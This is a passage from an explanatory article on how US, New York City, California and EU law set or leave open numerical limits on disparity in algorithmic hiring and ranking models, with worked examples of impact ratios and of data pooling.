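| In training, but not when ranking applicants | LambdaFair | Whether the purpose of changing group outcomes is enough |
| To correct each applicant's score | CIFRank, Div-Rank | The ban on adjusting test scores |
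| To fill places in the finished list | FA\*IR | The same ban, and the case law on quotas |

Defenders of group-aware training can also cite *Ricci*, where the Court wrote that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. Training likewise happens before the model ranks anyone. If a penalty leads the model to give less weight to gaps in employment, women may benefit on average, but a man with a gap benefits as much as a woman with one. In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Pauline Kim argues that a fairer model is not a departure from a single neutral one, because developers always choose the data, the target and the features, so an applicant has no right to the first version of a model.

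The opposing argument is that setting a numerical target differs from ordinary care in design. A developer who trains a model until Black women hold 10% of the top places has chosen the result by group, and someone the earlier model would have shortlisted loses a place. On this argument, it shouldn't matter that the model reaches the target through a weight on employment gaps rather than a bonus for race. The opinion also states that disparate-impact law protects majority groups equally, so White men could in principle challenge a model that selects them at a lower rate.

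The opinion itself seems to permit some of this work. Under its third limit, an employer's refusal to adopt an equally effective, less disparate practice is grounds for inferring discrimination. An employer has to compare the disparities of several models to find such a practice, and adopting it for that reason means intending to change the outcome for some group. The two passages are hard to reconcile unless a search among equally accurate models is lawful.

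No court appears to have ruled on a fairness penalty in a ranking model, so any view of its legality is a prediction. Choosing the less disparate of two equally accurate models seems the easiest to defend legally. Training a model to meet a fixed share for each race is much riskier. Reordering a finished list to reach that share is riskier still, though it can give the better trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

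On 6 July 2026, the EEOC published its rescission of its guidelines on voluntary affirmative action. Employers can no longer defend anything they do after that date by arguing that they relied on the guidelines in good faith (DirectEmployers, 2026). J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* explains that the rescission doesn't reverse *Weber* (1979) or *Johnson* (1987), in which the Supreme Court permitted certain affirmative action plans. But the Office of Legal Counsel suggests that later rulings have weakened both decisions.

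### New York City publishes the ratios

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results.

The city's rules require impact ratios for each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and each combination of the two. Two sexes and seven racial or ethnic categories make 14 intersectional groups. The rules go well beyond the federal guidelines, although they leave out age and disability. An auditor may omit the ratio for a category that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must then publish the category's size and its selection or scoring rate. For 1,000 applicants the limit is 20 people, so an auditor could omit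 the ratio for the group of 12 in the earlier example.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so it allows an employer to publish a ratio of 0.3 for Black women and keep using the tool. The law relies on applicants, journalists and lawyers to react to the published ratios. Many of them will compare the ratios with 0.8 anyway, and a published figure can become evidence in a suit under another law. The lack of a minimum has one advantage for small groups, since an uncertain ratio doesn't automatically decide whether a tool passes.

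The prescribed measure can fail to show a serious disparity at the top of a ranking. If a tool gives scores rather than decisions, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the model ranks 20 men first, then 30 men and 50 women in the next 80 places. Half of each sex is above the median, so the published impact ratio is 1, but an employer that interviews only the first 20 will interview no women.

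### California judges the employer's testing

California's Civil Rights Council issued rules, effective October 2025, that clarify that the state's employment discrimination law applies to automated decision systems and require employers to keep the related data for four years. The rules don't require a bias audit, but when someone brings a claim, a court or the state's civil rights agency can consider whether the employer tested for bias. They can also consider how good, recent and broad the testing was, what it found and what the employer did about it.

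An employer in California picks its own limit first, and a judge may later decide whether that limit was good enough. The 0.8 figure, which a California committee proposed in the 1970s, remains in state law because the state's employment regulations adopt the 1978 Uniform Guidelines by reference. A federal rescission does not by itself remove the guidelines from state law, so the figure could stay in force in California after the federal version is gone.

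California is also clearer than federal law on intersections. Since January 2025, its civil rights statutes have stated that protection extends to any combination of protected characteristics, so a Black woman does not have to base her claim on race or sex alone. The legislature did not set a maximum disparity between these intersectional groups or a minimum group size for meaningful statistics.

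### The European Union leaves it to the provider

The EU's AI Act classes systems as high-risk if they filter job applications, evaluate job candidates, decide on admission to education, assess creditworthiness or prioritize emergency patients. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or puts its name on it, must examine training data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The Act sets no maximum disparity and doesn't name a fairness measure.

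The EU AI Act requires providers to test a high-risk system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. Providers of hiring tools also carry out the conformity assessment themselves, without an outside body. The company that sells the ranking model therefore chooses the fairness measure, sets the threshold ε and checks whether the model passes, with no formal role for the people affected. Market surveillance authorities can examine the company's documentation later.

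As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring. The provider chooses the threshold under either timetable.

The Act does help providers test for intersectional bias by allowing them to process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict safeguards, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems. Without that permission, a provider could hardly calculate a selection rate for older migrant women. But such a result has limited force under EU discrimination law. In *Parris v Trinity College Dublin* (2016), which concerned a pension rule that disadvantaged older gay employees, the EU's Court of Justice held that age and sexual orientation could not together establish discrimination if neither did so alone. This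 is close to the reasoning in *DeGraffenreid*.

EU law sets a numeric threshold for pay gaps but not for hiring algorithms. The Pay Transparency Directive, adopted in 2023, requires larger employers to review pay jointly with workers' representatives if women's and men's average pay in a category of workers differs by at least 5%, unless they can justify the gap or close it within six months. As with the four-fifths rule, crossing the threshold starts an inquiry but doesn't prove discrimination. The directive also explicitly recognizes discrimination based on a combination of sex and other grounds.

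A European fairness threshold for AI could still come from a technical standard. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organizations, are drafting prEN 18283, which covers concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems. If the Commission accepts the standard and publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal, providers that follow it are presumed to comply with the parts of the AI Act it covers. Providers would then have a strong legal reason to meet any limit in the standard, although they could still show compliance in another way.

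Standards committees are well placed to specify how to calculate an impact ratio or report uncertainty for a group of 12, but they have less claim to decide how much inequality job applicants should accept. An earlier international report, ISO/IEC TR 24027, describes measures of bias without prescribing acceptable values. If the European standard does the same, the provider will again have to choose those values. Preferences like the low tolerances that loan-study participants chose would then affect European practice only if a provider decided to ask for them.

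| Rule | Limit on disparity | Who picks the number | Combinations of attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Guidelines (US) | Impact ratio of 0.8, with exceptions | Federal agencies, following a California committee | No duty to compare them |
| Local Law 144 (New York City) | None | Nobody | Sex by race and ethnicity |
| Employment rules (California) | 0.8 through the Uniform Guidelines; no separate limit for AI | The employer first, then a court or agency | Protected by statute |
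| AI Act (EU) | None | The provider | No specific requirement |
| Draft standard prEN 18283 (EU) | Still in draft | The standards committee, or the provider if the standard sets no limit | Still in draft |

### The unit of analysis

Even when a rule sets a number, the result depends on which decisions the auditor counts together. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the state had used a written test to decide which employees could be considered for promotion to supervisor. About 54% of Black candidates and 80% of White candidates passed, an impact ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23% of the original Black candidates and 13.5% of the White ones, so the process as a whole favoured Black candidates. The Supreme Court ruled that this "bottom line" was no defence, because the test had still blocked individual Black employees. Under the Uniform Guidelines, by contrast, agencies should usually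 not examine the parts of a process whose overall result has no adverse impact.

A ranking model is usually one part of a longer process, like Connecticut's test. It may also serve many jobs at many companies, so an auditor can pool the data from all of them. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examined 4 million applications to 156 employers and found adverse impact that disappeared when the data were pooled. Measured separately for each position, the adverse impact affected 25.87% of applications from Black applicants and 14.74% of those from Asian applicants.

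Pooling can even reverse a disparity. Suppose the same model screens applicants for two jobs:

| Job | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Black rate / White rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 of 100 (50%) | 105 of 300 (35%) | 0.70 |
| 2 | 30 of 300 (10%) | 7 of 100 (7%) | 0.70 |
| Both | 80 of 400 (20%) | 112 of 400 (28%) | 1.40 |

For each job, the selection rate for Black applicants falls below the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. When the data for the jobs are pooled, Black applicants have the highest selection rate and White applicants fall below the threshold, with a ratio of 0.71. This reversal happens because most Black applicants applied for the job that was easier to get.

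In New York City, an audit under Local Law 144 may combine data from several employers that use the same tool. A vendor could therefore accurately publish a pooled ratio above 0.8 for every group even if some employers select Black applicants at well under 0.8 times the highest group's rate.

Splitting the data by position leaves fewer applicants in each one, so chance has more effect on the results. If a position has 20 Black and 20 White applicants and a model selects each person with a probability of 25%, Black applicants will fall below four-fifths of the White rate about a third of the time by chance alone. If the auditor also divides each position by sex, age and disability, most groups will be too small to test. Lawmakers who adopt a ratio must therefore specify the unit and say how to combine evidence from many small positions without adding their applicants together. A sound default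 is to calculate the disparity within each position and average the results, with more weight on larger positions. In the two-job example, that average is 0.70, and the employer fails. If the rule doesn't specify the unit, the vendor can pool both jobs and report that Black applicants have the highest selection rate.
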